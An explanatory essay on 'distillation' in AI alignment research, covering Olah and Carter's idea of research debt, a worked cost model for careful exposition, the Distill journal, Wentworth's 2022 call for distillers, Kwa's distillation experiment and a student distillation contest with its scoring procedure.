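# Distillation in AI Alignment Research and the Example of Astral Codex Ten

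## Why poor explanation can slow a research field

In AI alignment research, distillation means explaining existing research so that other people can understand and use it, and a distiller is someone who mainly does this work. The term is unrelated to model distillation, the technique of training a small AI model on a large one's outputs. The term became common in the field in 2022, when people working on alignment complained that too few writers could explain its research clearly. Contests, courses and explainer projects followed, and some in the field cited Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten as a good example of distillation.

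AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want and do not harm them. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, collected around 3,000 of its articles and sorted them into five groups. Four of the groups cover agents that act in an environment, tools such as language models, human values, and governance. The largest group, "alignment foundations", covers attempts to make the field's basic concepts clear enough to treat formally. Output grew from fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 to over 400 by 2022.

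Much of this work never appeared in a journal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, founded LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning, in 2009. Its developers later built the Alignment Forum, which launched on 29 October 2018, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. The forum has a small membership of researchers, and its posts also appear automatically on LessWrong. The developers said that had they been working two decades earlier, they might have started a journal or a conference, but a forum promised much faster review. Kirchner and colleagues counted 2,138 articles on the Alignment Forum against 707 preprints, and found that theory tended to go to the forum and applied work to the preprint server.

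Some arguments appeared in an even rawer form, as chat logs. In late 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, began publishing the MIRI conversations, in which he and other alignment researchers argued about how hard alignment is and how quickly AI will advance.

Astral Codex Ten is a blog that Alexander, a psychiatrist, has written since early 2021 as the successor to Slate Star Codex. It covers medicine, politics, forecasting and AI for a general audience. In 2022 he started working through the MIRI conversations on the blog, hoping to go slowly enough not to scare off readers who wanted little about AI.

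### Research debt

The argument that poor explanation slows a field comes largely from one essay, *Research Debt* (2017), which Chris Olah mostly wrote and Shan Carter illustrated while both worked on Google's Brain research team. Olah compares learning a subject to climbing a mountain. Each new researcher struggles to the top and adds a stone there, so the next person has further to climb. People treat the climb as a rite of passage, but Olah thinks much of it is avoidable, because good tutorials, reviews and textbooks would work like staircases. Research debt is the effort later readers must spend because nobody digested or explained the ideas well. Olah adapts the term from "technical debt", which programmers use for writing software in a way that is quick now but makes more work later.

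The essay lists four forms of debt, which editors at LessWrong later copied in full onto the site's own topic page:

- Poor exposition: no good explanation of an important idea exists, so everyone has to struggle with the original.
- Undigested ideas: the idea is still in the rough state in which somebody first had it, before anyone found the right analogies and vocabulary.
- Bad abstractions and notation: a field gets stuck with its earliest formalism. Olah's examples are the convention that makes an object with extra electrons negative, and the number pi, which some mathematicians would like to replace with its double.
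- Noise: papers pour out, and a reader has to fight each one just to extract a one-sentence summary. Olah and Carter think experts feel research debt mainly in this form.

Noise and undigested ideas are easy to find in alignment research of the period. By the Alignment Forum's third birthday, according to *Welcome & FAQ!*, several hundred researchers had written about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments. The forum also made it easy to publish half-formed thoughts, which some users considered its great merit. An independent researcher reported in *Forum participation as a research strategy* that commenting felt more like play than work, that posts took more effort, and that the best ideas had come out of such exchanges. But a thread that helps its participants think can be miserable for someone who arrives two years later. In *Gathering thoughts on Distillation*, which was circulating by October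 2019, a member of the LessWrong team proposed that users flag long discussions, that somebody write them up, and that the original participants mark whether each write-up was a fair account of their views. One commenter saw a prior problem, which was that people on the site often just stopped replying, and an outsider could not tell whether they had changed their minds or got fed up.

Kirchner and colleagues blame the field's emphasis on speed for a diffuse literature in which newcomers get lost, and they call the lack of a coherent overview a major bottleneck. They measured the number and type of articles, but not how long newcomers took to learn the field or how many projects were duplicated. Olah and Carter do not measure these either. The claim that research debt slows a field therefore rests mostly on an argument about who has to do the work of understanding.

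### The cost model

Writers and readers share the effort of getting an idea across, which Olah and Carter call interpretive labor. A writer can spend weeks making an idea easy to understand, or do the minimum and leave readers to work it out. With one reader, it hardly matters who does the work. With many, the writer needs to do it only once, while every reader has to do it separately. Olah and Carter note that Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save about 30 hours in all.

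A side note in the essay gives the general version. Take N researchers who all want to follow one another's work. Each writes one explanation, which costs *a* hours, and reads the other N − 1, which cost *b* hours apiece. Each person's bill is

*a* + *b*(N − 1)

which for a large group is close to the essay's *a* + *b*N. The writing term stays the same as the group grows, while the reading term rises with every new member. The two costs also trade against each other, since a writer who spends more on *a* can lower *b* for everyone else.

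Olah and Carter don't give a break-even rule, but one is simple to derive. Suppose a writer spends *e* extra hours on an explanation and this saves each reader *s* hours. With R readers the total saving is R × *s*, so the extra work saves time overall once R is larger than *e*/*s*. If everyone in a group of N people takes this extra care, each person spends *e* more hours writing and saves *s* hours on each of N − 1 readings, so the same rule applies with N − 1 in place of R.

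Suppose a hasty write-up takes 10 hours to produce and 5 hours to understand, while a careful one takes 50 hours to produce and 3 to understand. The careful version takes 40 more hours to produce but saves each reader 2 hours, so it saves time overall if it has more than 20 readers.

| People in the group | Hours per person, hasty write-ups | Hours per person, careful write-ups |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 60 | 80 |
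| 21 | 110 | 110 |
| 101 | 510 | 350 |

*All figures are invented. Each person writes one piece and reads everyone else's.*

In the group of 11, careful explanation is a waste of time. In the group of 101 it saves each person 160 hours.

The same formula gives the largest number of colleagues each person can keep up with. If each person has 500 hours a year for this (also an invented figure), hasty write-ups allow (500 − 10)/5 = 98 colleagues and careful ones allow (500 − 50)/3 = 150. In larger fields, people stop trying to read everything and specialise, which Olah and Carter describe as a defence mechanism. They argue that as research debt piles up, the field fragments and its members find it harder to build on each other's results.

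A few of the rule's assumptions matter a lot for alignment. It treats all hours as equal. If an hour of a leading theorist's time is worth five of a newcomer's, the break-even point in the example moves from 20 readers to 100, and the Alignment Forum opened with only 50 to 100 members. A technical post that only a dozen colleagues will ever work through does not reach break-even on present readers alone. The case for explaining it well then depends on people who have not joined the field yet, and nobody knows how many there will be. The rule also ignores mistakes. A simplified account that leaves out something important may waste more of its readers' time than it saves.

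Anecdotal evidence suggests that small circles can get by on bad explanations. One mathematician in the 2022 discussion about distillers worked in both arithmetic geometry, where authors are expected to explain their work thoroughly, and enumerative geometry, where incomplete explanations are normal. The mathematician granted that this sometimes let enumerative geometers move faster, but was still sceptical about excusing alignment researchers from explaining their work.

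### Why researchers do not distil

The formula adds up time across a whole group, but the author alone spends the extra 40 hours on careful writing, while the readers save time. In the table's largest group, everyone is better off if everyone writes carefully, yet any single author does better still by writing hastily and reading other people's careful work. So research debt can persist even when everyone in the field can see that it leaves them worse off.

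Olah and Carter come to a similar view from experience. They accept that some researchers explain their work poorly to make it look difficult or to keep competitors from catching up, but they doubt that this drives most good researchers. In their account, the main problem is that explaining work takes time away from getting new results, and researchers are rewarded for results. They write that lots of people want to do distillation, but aspiring distillers have no career path, few places to learn and few role models. They attribute this to colleagues not regarding distillation as a real research contribution. Olah admits in a note that other fields may differ, or that he may not be cynical enough.

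Olah and Carter argue that a good explanation usually transforms an idea, and that finding the new form can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. Delegating the work to people without expertise, whose time is less valuable, would therefore not solve the problem. Nor would having one expert write a textbook, because that person would not have enough energy to rework every idea from scratch. Olah and Carter want specialists who understand the research as well as the people doing it and who spend their time on explanation, much as some scientists specialise in theory and others in experiment.

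Gabriel Goh wrote an article about momentum, a standard trick for speeding up the training of machine-learning models, and turned his mental picture of the mathematics into an interactive diagram. The editors of Distill (2018) reported that he found gaps in his own thinking while building the diagram. Someone who only tidied up his prose would not have found them. This is one case, and the editors picked it as a showpiece, but it shows that explaining can turn into research.

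### The journal Distill

In the same week as the essay, Olah and Carter announced *Distill*, an online journal for clear explanations of machine learning, with OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research among the partners (Carter and Olah, 2017). A peer-reviewed journal might persuade sceptical colleagues to count explanations as research.

Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) uses t-SNE, a method for drawing complicated data as a flat picture, to illustrate what the journal Distill offered. An ordinary paper might report only that t-SNE gave meaningful results under certain settings, leaving a researcher unable to say how it compares with other methods. Distill's article explained where the method comes from and how its pictures behave, and it let readers change the settings and watch the result.

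The Distill Prize for clear explanation was legally separate from the journal, which neither funded nor awarded it. The prize had an initial endowment of $125,000 for awards of about $10,000 each. According to Distill, the money came from Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Dean of Google, DeepMind and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* records a $25,000 grant in March 2017 from the funder's programme on risks from advanced AI. The grant linked the project to AI safety five years before the alignment field took up the word "distillation". Open Philanthropy's staff hoped that a habit of understanding machine-learning systems thoroughly would make undesirable side effects less likely, and that the prize would introduce them to researchers who might also think clearly about AI risk. They estimated a 60% chance that the prize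 would have gone ahead just as well without them.

By August 2018, Distill had published 12 papers and drawn over a million readers. Its papers averaged 23 citations each, which would have put it in the top 2% of journals, though the editors noted that this measure favors a journal that publishes so little. Few researchers had the design skills for such articles, so volunteer editors spent as much as 20 to 80 hours per article coaching them.

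By the break-even rule, that coaching looks worthwhile. A million readers over 12 papers is roughly 83,000 each, so 80 hours of coaching breaks even if each reader saves about three and a half seconds. Many of those readers surely only glanced at the page. But if just 3% read closely, the same share that opened the runnable code in articles that included it, saving each of them two minutes would still make up for the coaching time, though not the author's own time.

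On 2 July 2021, Distill's editors announced a one-year hiatus that they said might become indefinite (Distill, 2021), and the site now describes Distill as a journal that operated from 2016 to 2021. Several volunteers had burned out. Editors had to mentor authors and then accept or reject their articles, which both sides found difficult, and some critics complained that the journal published too many articles by its own editors. The editors had also stopped believing that a journal would lead institutions to take this kind of work more seriously. They thought that open-minded institutions take good work seriously wherever it appears, and that conservative ones had not changed because of a journal. In their view, the main obstacle was the effort such articles take and the rare mix of scientific and design skill they need. They recommended that most authors publish on their own websites.

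Distill is the closest thing to a test of the essay's diagnosis, and the result is mixed. Founding a journal turned out to be a difficult way to provide recognition, but the essay's other claim, that distillation is as demanding as research, held up. An explanation can go unwritten even when it would benefit readers far more than the effort of writing it, because a few skilled people do the work and the readers' gains don't come back to them. Alignment had the further disadvantage of far fewer readers to justify that effort than Distill, which had a huge audience of machine-learning practitioners.

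### How the word reached alignment

The idea spread slowly. A user posted a link to the essay on LessWrong in July 2018, and the link has 25 points and two comments. The dated list on LessWrong's *Distillation & Pedagogy* topic page shows interest growing from 2020, when editors wrote up the page and another user asked for examples of great distillers. By March 2022, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people looking for the most effective ways to do good, urged readers to adopt the essay's vocabulary and consider distillation as a career. It argued that people outside research also need to understand it, since research on preventing disease is useless unless the people who write health policy understand it. On 23 March 2022, the researchers behind infra-Bayesianism, a notoriously difficult mathematical theory of how an agent should reason about a world too complex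 for it to model, advertised a job for someone to help communicate it. Twelve days later, John Wentworth's *Call For Distillers* (2022) brought the idea to a wide audience in alignment, and a student contest opened the same month.

Some commenters on Wentworth's post objected to the word "distillation". One wished that people would say "pedagogy", because distilling in chemistry removes the excess until something concentrated is left, and the commenter thought that good teaching usually does the reverse. A dense proof with hardly any English in it is already concentrated, and learners need the same proof with stories and diagrams, explained several times from different angles. Another said that the field needed something closer to "dilution & blending". This person could often put the core of an idea in a few sentences, but the reader would then face too many missing steps.

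Others objected to "pedagogy" as a replacement because it also covers matters like how often to break up a lecture. One commenter preferred "explainer" as the name for both the text and the job. A reader who asked LessWrong *What are your favorite examples of distillation* had distinguished the terms differently, describing distillation as more opinionated than pedagogy and more focused on clarity. One defender of "distillation" pictured a distiller boiling off a paper's jargon until the main ideas remained. At least one person found the term off-putting and asked why alignment could not use "writing", "teaching" and "explaining", as other fields do.

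Part of this is taste, but the choice of word can change what people produce. Someone who thinks the job is to concentrate an idea will write a summary, whereas the essay advocates reworking the idea, which may well make it longer than the original. A few commenters went further and questioned whether distillation is a separate activity at all. One pointed out that original researchers also get confused by what they read and work their way out of it, and that someone who studies a paper to teach it may discover that it is wrong.

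## The 2022 call for distillers

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who was working on a mathematical theory of abstraction, published *Call For Distillers* on LessWrong on 4 April 2022. The post takes about three minutes to read, and about forty later posts and comments link to it, including a few posted on both LessWrong and the EA Forum.

Wentworth opens by claiming that many technical alignment researchers are "bad-to-mediocre" at writing up their results so that other people can follow them, and that those who do it reasonably well spend a lot of time on intuitive explanations, which delays new results. He cites his own experience as evidence. A couple of months earlier, he had published a proof that two definitions of an abstraction are equivalent. The first defines it as information that repeats in many places within a system, and the second as information that still matters far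 away. (Temperature is a rough example, since any small sample of a gas reveals it and it is most of what a distant observer needs to know.) He had worked out the rough mathematics about two months before publishing the proof, and he blamed the delay on the work of explaining it. He still didn't think the explanation was very good, and he had not yet written anything that made clear why the result was interesting.

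Olah and Carter had focused mostly on the time readers lose, while Wentworth described a bottleneck for researchers, who either explain a result properly and publish late or publish early and leave readers to struggle.

### The two roles

Wentworth proposed two kinds of job to shorten the queue. One is the independent distiller, who explains other people's published research without working with them. The distiller adds what a terse paper leaves out: why anyone wanted the result, fresh examples, the short intuitive story behind the proof, and how that story relates to the intended use. His example was Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about alignment arguments.

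An adjunct distiller joins one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up what they are thinking and why. This saves the researchers time and lets outsiders see more of the work. Wentworth also expected it to speed up the research directly, since a good example can help someone who is still trying to prove something. His example of an adjunct distiller was Mark Xu, who had written up some of the thinking of Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano, both prominent alignment researchers. Wentworth believed Xu did this on the way to becoming a researcher himself. He called that a good strategy and expected many people to follow it, although he thought long-term specialists would become better at distillation. If he was right about both, many adjunct distillers would leave the role at about the time they became good at it.

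Wentworth thought two abilities were especially scarce. A distiller has to come up with intuitive examples unprompted, while reading a proof or talking one through, and find the core story in the argument. Both abilities are closer to mathematics than to prose, and writing and drawing come after them. The distiller also does most of the interpretive work, so that the researcher doesn't have to explain everything slowly and the reader doesn't have to decode the result. An adjunct distiller needs to produce decent write-ups often, without too much perfectionism.

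Wentworth advised would-be independent distillers to pick some research, explain it, and show the results to a grant-maker such as the Long Term Future Fund. Adjuncts have a harder time starting because they need somebody to work with. He suggested that they simply ask, which he said works surprisingly well, or first interview a researcher about one piece of work and write that up. This advice was too brief for at least one reader, a chemistry student who saw the EA Forum copy of the post and was excited by it but did not know which research was worth explaining or what a great distillation looked like.

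Some commenters thought the job already existed under another name, and two suggested hiring technical writers, who explain complicated products for a living. Science communicators were another candidate, but someone in the thread rejected them because they tend to put entertainment ahead of accuracy and often mislead people by accident. On this view, a distiller has to understand the ideas deeply and convey their core correctly, and the work succeeds when researchers use the explanation. Wentworth had made the same distinction more mildly in the post, noting that Miles aims at a more popular audience than he had in mind. But he added that people in the field had found the videos useful, so an explanation made for the public can still reach researchers. One commenter had already nominated Scott Alexander, who then joined the thread.

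### Who wanted explanations, and who would pay

One reader responded that they were looking for distillers and would happily pay them. Another, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, said it was hiring research assistants and fellows whose work would include distillation. A third thought that some organisation should create a salaried post, since an employee would get mentorship and security that someone living on individual grants would not.

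Readers also proposed payment schemes. One would have set a price for explaining each paper, which would rise with the votes the explanation earned on the Alignment Forum. In another, researchers would have pledged their own money to the explanations they most wanted, and a grant-maker would have matched it. Wentworth listed the pieces of his work that he would like explained, but he declined to offer bounties because he didn't want the overhead. He pointed out that distillations of his work were for everyone except him, so other people were better placed to pay.

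The best-documented demand for distillers was a job explaining infra-Bayesianism, advertised shortly before the call. In that theory, an agent that cannot settle on one probability distribution keeps a set of them and plans for the worst case in the set. In *Job Offering: Help Communicate Infrabayesianism* (2022), Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who thought the theory very promising, reported that several people he had talked to "bounced off" the existing write-ups. He was tempted to conclude that nearly everyone did. He had worked carefully through the first three posts and returned to his notes more than once, but he still could not confidently use the ideas in his research when they seemed relevant.

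This is stronger evidence than a newcomer's confusion would be, because Demski had the training and motivation and had spent many hours on the theory. The advertisement asked for someone who could fully understand the mathematics (mainly topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis), had good judgement about exposition and could edit well. The work would probably include re-explaining the theory from the ground up and helping to write a textbook and exercises. In Wentworth's terms, this was an adjunct job. In *Infrabayesianism*, Morgan Rogers (2022) passed the advertisement on to a chat group for category theorists and described AI safety as a fragmented field with a few advanced frameworks that only a small number of people could follow.

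The comments under the advertisement show what kind of explanation was missing. One reader had gone back to the posts and looked for lecture videos without finding any, and still couldn't say in words what an inframeasure, one of the theory's basic objects, was. Someone replied with a plain explanation a few paragraphs long. Another reader said a podcast interview was the first treatment they hadn't given up on. A few short, informal explanations therefore already existed, but one commenter wanted a self-contained article of 5 to 15 pages, between the summaries and the full series of posts. A mathematician who had also given up on the original posts brought up pay. People who don't yet understand a theory can't tell whether it is worth their time, so the salary may decide whether they try.

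According to a later reply under the advertisement, someone took the job and produced material. Diffractor, Parker and Garrod (2022) published *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* that September, for readers who wanted to learn to develop their own proofs in the theory. Diffractor, who had created the theory's original posts with Vanessa Kosoy, acknowledged remarks that those posts were formidable to get through. A beginner-friendly video series came out the same month and earned 140 points on LessWrong. But the site's list of posts on distillation also contains a 24-minute explanation of infra-Bayesianism from January 2021, more than a year before Demski described nearly everyone bouncing off the theory. Either the people he talked to had not read it, or a careful write-up by a capable person had not been enough.

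Calls for distillers continued into the summer. "Another call for EA distillers", posted on the EA Forum on 3 August 2022, earned 68 points, about as many as the forum's copy of Wentworth's post. FAR AI, a nonprofit that started that July to do technical research on AI safety, later invited applications for a related job, *Technical Communications Specialist (Expression of Interest)*. It wanted someone with skills from technical writing and graphic design to presentations, websites and social media, who could bring its findings to scientists and "other key stakeholders". That is closer to a communications job than to the role of Wentworth's adjunct, who sits in on the mathematics and supplies examples.

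### What one distillation cost

Three weeks after his call, as an experiment, Wentworth published a short proof in *Coherence of Distributed Decisions With Different Inputs Implies Conditioning* (2022) without the examples or motivation that would normally make it readable, and asked for someone else to write the understandable version. Thomas Kwa did so ten days later in *Deriving Conditional Expected Utility from Pareto-Efficient Decisions* (2022), and kept a rough record of his time.

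The argument is small enough to follow in full. Kwa's main example is a person who chooses restaurants from online reviews. Call the true state of the restaurants X and the reviews f(X), since they reveal only part of it. The person has a rule A that assigns a choice to every set of reviews they might see. Suppose that the rule is Pareto-efficient, which means that no other rule would do better in some possible world without doing worse in another. By a well-known result in economics, there is then a weight P[X] for each world, with the weights adding up to 1, such that the rule maximises

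Σ P[X] · u(A(f(X)), X)

where the sum runs over all possible worlds and u is the quality of the meal. The weights play the part of probabilities. Now take one particular set of reviews, *o*. The choice A(*o*) affects only those terms of the sum in which the person would see *o*, so the other terms don't matter for this choice. The remaining terms add up to

P[f(X) = *o*] · E[u(A, X) | f(X) = *o*]

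The first factor does not depend on the choice, so the best choice maximises the second, the expected quality of the meal given the reviews. Someone who never wastes an opportunity in this sense acts as if they were taking account of evidence in the textbook way, even if they never studied probability.

Wentworth's post describes an agent that makes many decisions, each based on different information. Kwa did not understand why it needed more than one decision, even after asking Wentworth. In the thread under the request, Wentworth admitted that his explanation had not been very good and tried again. If the agent makes only one decision, an observer can describe it as caring only about restaurant reviews, not the restaurants. Once it makes enough decisions based on different sources, a description in terms of one underlying world becomes more compact and also rules out some behaviour. Wentworth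 did not yet have an example to prove that last claim. Kwa's write-up illustrates it with an agent that picks the highest-rated restaurants on one review site and the lowest-rated on another. With enough inconsistencies of this kind, there may be no property of restaurants that the agent could be maximising.

The work took Kwa about three days. He understood the mathematics in two or three hours and spent most of the remaining time explaining it. He also used about two hours of Wentworth's time on drafts and conversations. Wentworth had estimated that writing the explanation himself would take one full day, or three to four hours if the idea was fresh in his mind from a recent conversation.

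| Who writes the explanation | Wentworth's hours | Kwa's hours |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth, with the idea fresh in his mind | 3–4 | 0 |
| Wentworth, starting from scratch | 8 | 0 |
| Kwa, with Wentworth's help | 2 | 24 |

*Wentworth's estimates and Kwa's record, counting a day as eight hours.*

Kwa's version took 26 more hours of work than the bare proof. If it gives readers the same understanding in half an hour, instead of the two and a half hours Kwa needed, it saves each of them two hours, so by the break-even rule it breaks even after 13 readers. Wentworth's own day of work would have broken even after four.

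Delegating the work saved Wentworth six hours and took Kwa 24, so it makes sense only if an hour of Wentworth's time is worth more than four of Kwa's. If the idea had been fresh in Wentworth's mind, delegating would have saved only one to two hours, and the threshold would have been between 12 and 24 of Kwa's hours. A practised distiller would surely be faster, and some of Kwa's hours were training, which has its own value.

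Kwa was not pleased with the result. He thought he had used too many words on a fairly obvious point, and wondered whether Wentworth saw more depth in it than he did. He concluded that Wentworth, who already wrote better than most alignment researchers, was the wrong author to distil. Christiano's famously opaque posts looked like a better target. Kwa guessed that many of the most valuable distillations would come from doing the adjunct's job of talking to researchers about things they were too busy to write down.

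A reader named Jacob had offered $500 for a good distillation of the proof, or about $21 an hour for Kwa's three days. Wentworth had not put up a bounty, mainly because somebody would have to judge the entries. Wentworth told Jacob to read the distillation and check whether he now understood the title. Jacob spent two hours on the two posts, could not understand the subject well enough to judge, and apologised. He was still willing to pay if somebody he trusted vouched for Kwa's version. His two hours are the only record of a reader's time, and they are longer than the half hour assumed above. They don't prove that the distillation failed, because judging is harder than reading.

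LessWrong users gave the call 209 points and 44 comments, and gave Kwa's distillation 24 points and one comment. Many more people showed enthusiasm for distillation than for this example of it, though a narrow piece of mathematics usually draws fewer votes than a post about the state of the field, and votes don't measure readership.

### Objections

One of the commenters who doubted that distillation is a separate activity suspected that the idea of a distiller comes from thinking of alignment as mathematics, where the unit of work is a theorem that someone may have written up badly. Much of alignment is messier, because people argue from different assumptions across blogs, papers and talks, and retract claims. Explaining a position in such a dispute is already a way of taking part in it. A researcher added that they had spent their first months in the field writing unoriginal explanations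 and found it a great way to learn.

Another commenter defended the division of labour, on the grounds that many people who want to become alignment researchers would not be very good at it, and that some of them could do more good as distillers. This is hard to reconcile with Olah and Carter's view that a good explanation takes as much understanding as the original discovery. Kwa's experience partly supports each side. During the work, a would-be distiller noticed that some probabilities were missing from Wentworth's sums, and Kwa's questions led to a better explanation of why the result needs many decisions. A colleague or referee makes the same kinds of contribution. But understanding the proof took only about a tenth of Kwa's time, so explaining it well was a large task in its own right, and one that a good researcher could be slow at.

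Another worry, shared by the mathematician who compared two branches of geometry, was that distillers would excuse researchers from explaining their own work. One reader doubted that anyone could do useful mathematics without already having examples and an intuitive story in mind, which the author could simply write down. Wentworth's account of his habits partly answers this. He said an idea like the one in his bare proof would normally stay in his notebook, and he would write it up mainly if it came up in conversation. The experiment therefore gave readers a terse post where they would probably have had nothing. The remaining risks are that authors who would have explained their work stop doing so, or that nobody distills the terse posts. Infra-Bayesianism had already gone a long time without a readable account.

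One objection was that distilling could damage a person's reputation. A commenter had rewritten a chapter of the *Handbook of the Biology of Aging* in livelier language, with more examples and full credit to its author, and planned to post it on a blog. When the commenter described this plan on a Reddit forum for academics, several people called it plagiarism and said that anyone considering it was unfit for graduate school. The commenter inferred that academics accept reviews and journalism, which combine many sources, but see a rewrite of a single source as theft or laziness. The commenter advised distillers to be extremely careful, to consider keeping their distillations private, and to clear each one with the original author.

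Another commenter, who claimed to know academic attitudes well, found this hard to believe. They said that a sentence at the top with the author's name and a link would almost always be enough, and that academics generally like it when people try to understand their work. The first commenter conceded that the word "publish" had at first led some of the Reddit users to picture a journal article that passed off the ideas as new, but said that most did not soften after a correction. The warning probably matters more for somebody who hopes for a university career than for somebody writing on LessWrong, where Wentworth was publicly asking people to rewrite his posts.

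### How strong the case for a bottleneck was

In May 2022 the LessWrong user riceissa published a critique of the call, *How to get people to produce more great exposition* (2022). In it, riceissa argued that encouraging or paying people to explain things works best if many of them already know how, and that almost nobody does. Even good explainers succeed only sometimes or with great effort, and the skill is hard to learn alone, so encouragement and money would produce a lot of mediocre explanations. Instead, riceissa favoured studying exposition as a science to work out what makes an explanation good. One commenter agreed, saying that most distillations on the site, including a fair number of their own, had taught the writer something and been useless to nearly everyone else.

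Wentworth agreed with the criticism. He said the call had been worth writing because it took him little effort, but he did not think it had "addressed the primary bottleneck to creating more good distillations". He was more hopeful about finding talent. He argued that great explainers should be unusually easy to spot, because their work is public and even a non-expert can tell whether it helped. The main risk, he said, is that readers only feel they understand, which they can mostly avoid by using what they learned. Jacob's two hours suggest that this check is harder than it sounds.

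The critique concerns how to get good explanations. It would take different evidence to show whether a lack of them was holding alignment research back. Researchers could time comparable readers on an original text or its distillation, then give them a problem that requires the idea. They could also look for a result that others ignored until somebody explained it and then began to build on, or for projects that duplicated earlier work because nobody could follow it.

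Wentworth's one example was a delayed post. The post's two-month delay is calendar time, and he did not say how many of those days he spent writing. He estimated a single day for the later proof, a much smaller result, which suggests that a write-up can also wait because other things come first. Demski's account is better evidence because it describes a researcher who wanted to use a theory and couldn't, but it shows only that the theory was hard to absorb. One reader of the job advertisement expected infra-Bayesianism to take decades to spread even if it proved as important as causal graphs, the diagrams of cause and effect that Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, which most people were slow to adopt. If that reader is right, any new mathematics takes time to spread, and a distiller can shorten the delay only so far.

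The offers of money are also evidence, though mostly of interest. A salaried job shows that somebody thought the problem worth a person's working time, while a $500 prize is a much smaller commitment. The most practical proposal in the thread for finding out more was to borrow a method from software design by sitting beside a reader from the intended audience, asking them to think aloud, and watching where they get stuck. This would have taken an afternoon. Kwa's record, the closest thing to a measurement that came out of the call, covers the writer's hours but not the readers'.

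## Prizes for explanations

On 13 April 2022, nine days after Wentworth's call, the effective altruism group EA UC Berkeley opened the AI Safety Distillation Contest, which offered money for distillations. Aris Richardson, who ran the contest, set out its terms in *Calling for Student Submissions* (2022) and gave the shortage of distillers as one reason for it.

Richardson listed three ways the contest might be useful. It could introduce alignment to computer science students who had never heard of it, draw in students who were already interested, and "potentially" produce useful distillations. The rules were designed mainly for recruitment. Any university student in the world could enter, including master's and doctoral students, but Richardson left these graduate students out of most of the advertising so as not to intimidate undergraduates. Graduates with jobs and self-taught researchers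 asked to take part, and Richardson turned them down because the point was to build up university groups.

Entrants had to choose a piece of alignment research, say which part they were distilling, and write a clearer explanation that included a new example or application. If the original was about an unsolved problem, they could also propose a solution. Richardson advised them to explain the most confusing part of the text and to read related work, so that they could show readers how the idea connected to other research. Requiring a new example was a good choice, because a student who doesn't understand a paper can still paraphrase it but will find it much harder to invent an example that fits. Wentworth had also named inventing examples as one of the two scarce abilities in a distiller.

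Akash Wasil, who helped to set up the contest, chose the recommended reading:

- technical papers from the Alignment Fundamentals curriculum, especially the optional ones
- Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles*, a step-by-step case that advanced AI could be dangerous
- Evan Hubinger's *Risks from Learned Optimization*, on the possibility that training produces a system with goals of its own
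- posts by Wentworth, including one arguing that people's values refer to things in their own mental models of the world, which a machine may not share
- debates about outer alignment (whether the training objective matches what people want) and inner alignment (whether the trained system actually pursues that objective)
- the *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* report, on getting an AI to reveal what it knows when people can't check the answer

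Students could pick something else, but Richardson warned that the judges might not find it convoluted enough to need distilling. A commenter suggested adding infra-Bayesianism, whose need for an explainer was the best documented. It was probably too hard for most undergraduates, and organizers who want many entrants have a reason to avoid the texts that most need explaining.

Richardson offered a first prize of $2,500, a second of $1,250, up to five of $500 and up to ten of $250, for a total of up to $8,750. The original deadline was 20 May, but the *AIMS Distillation Contest Submission Form* (2022) gives 27 May. (AIMS, for Artificial Intelligence Misalignment Solutions, was Richardson's series of contests.) On the form, Richardson asked entrants how many hours of reading and writing they had done only because of the contest. The answers would have shown how much extra work the prizes prompted,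 but Richardson did not publish them with the results.

### How the judges scored the entries

One commenter worried that a distillation could look good while containing mistakes that only a specialist would notice. Richardson replied that at least one full-time alignment researcher would probably read the entries. In the end, the contest had five judges, all working on alignment, and two of them scored each entry.

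The judges gave points for depth of understanding, clarity, length, originality and accessibility. The original call also listed points for rigour, but Richardson's later account of the scoring does not include them. Each judge added a gut rating from 1 to 10, made without regard to the other criteria, and could award any number of "X-Factor" points to an entry that was exceptional in a way the criteria didn't cover.

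Some judges are more generous than others, so Richardson divided each score by the judge's average. An entry that got 50 from a judge whose average was 40 had an adjusted score of 50/40 = 1.25. Nineteen entries had adjusted scores above 1 from both judges, which was more than the 17 prizes. Richardson ranked all the adjusted scores for these entries in one list, from highest to lowest, and added each entry's two ranks, with the lowest total winning.

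Suppose there are three judges whose averages are 40, 30 and 50, and three entries:

| Entry | Raw scores (judge's average) | Adjusted scores | Places in the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 (40) and 36 (30) | 1.25 and 1.20 | 2 and 3 | 5 |
| B | 48 (30) and 51 (50) | 1.60 and 1.02 | 1 and 6 | 7 |
| C | 46 (40) and 55 (50) | 1.15 and 1.10 | 4 and 5 | 9 |

*Invented scores, put through the contest's procedure.*

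Entry B has the highest average adjusted score, 1.31 against 1.23 for A, but A wins because both judges liked it. Adding ranks rather than scores limits how much one enthusiastic judge can raise an entry's standing. Richardson also reviewed entries whose judges had disagreed, in case a good one had been missed. One of them had such a high score from one judge that it qualified anyway, and it received $500 after an error turned up in the record of its scores.

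Dividing by a judge's average corrects for generosity but not for how widely the judge spreads the scores. Of two judges who average 40, one who scores only between 38 and 42 can't give an adjusted score above 1.05, while one who scores between 20 and 60 can give 1.5. X-Factor points also lower the adjusted scores of the other entries that judge read. The 48 entries were each read twice, so the five judges read about 19 each. If a judge with an average of 40 adds 38 X-Factor points to one of 19 entries, the average rises to 42, and the adjusted score of someone else's entry that scored 50 drops from 1.25 to 1.19.

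The judges seemed to agree more than chance would predict. If each had rated half of the 48 entries above average, and their opinions had been unrelated, about 12 entries would have been above average with both judges, but 19 were. A few terrible entries could explain some of the gap, because they would lower the averages and leave more than half of the entries above them. Still, the judges were probably responding to real differences between the entries.

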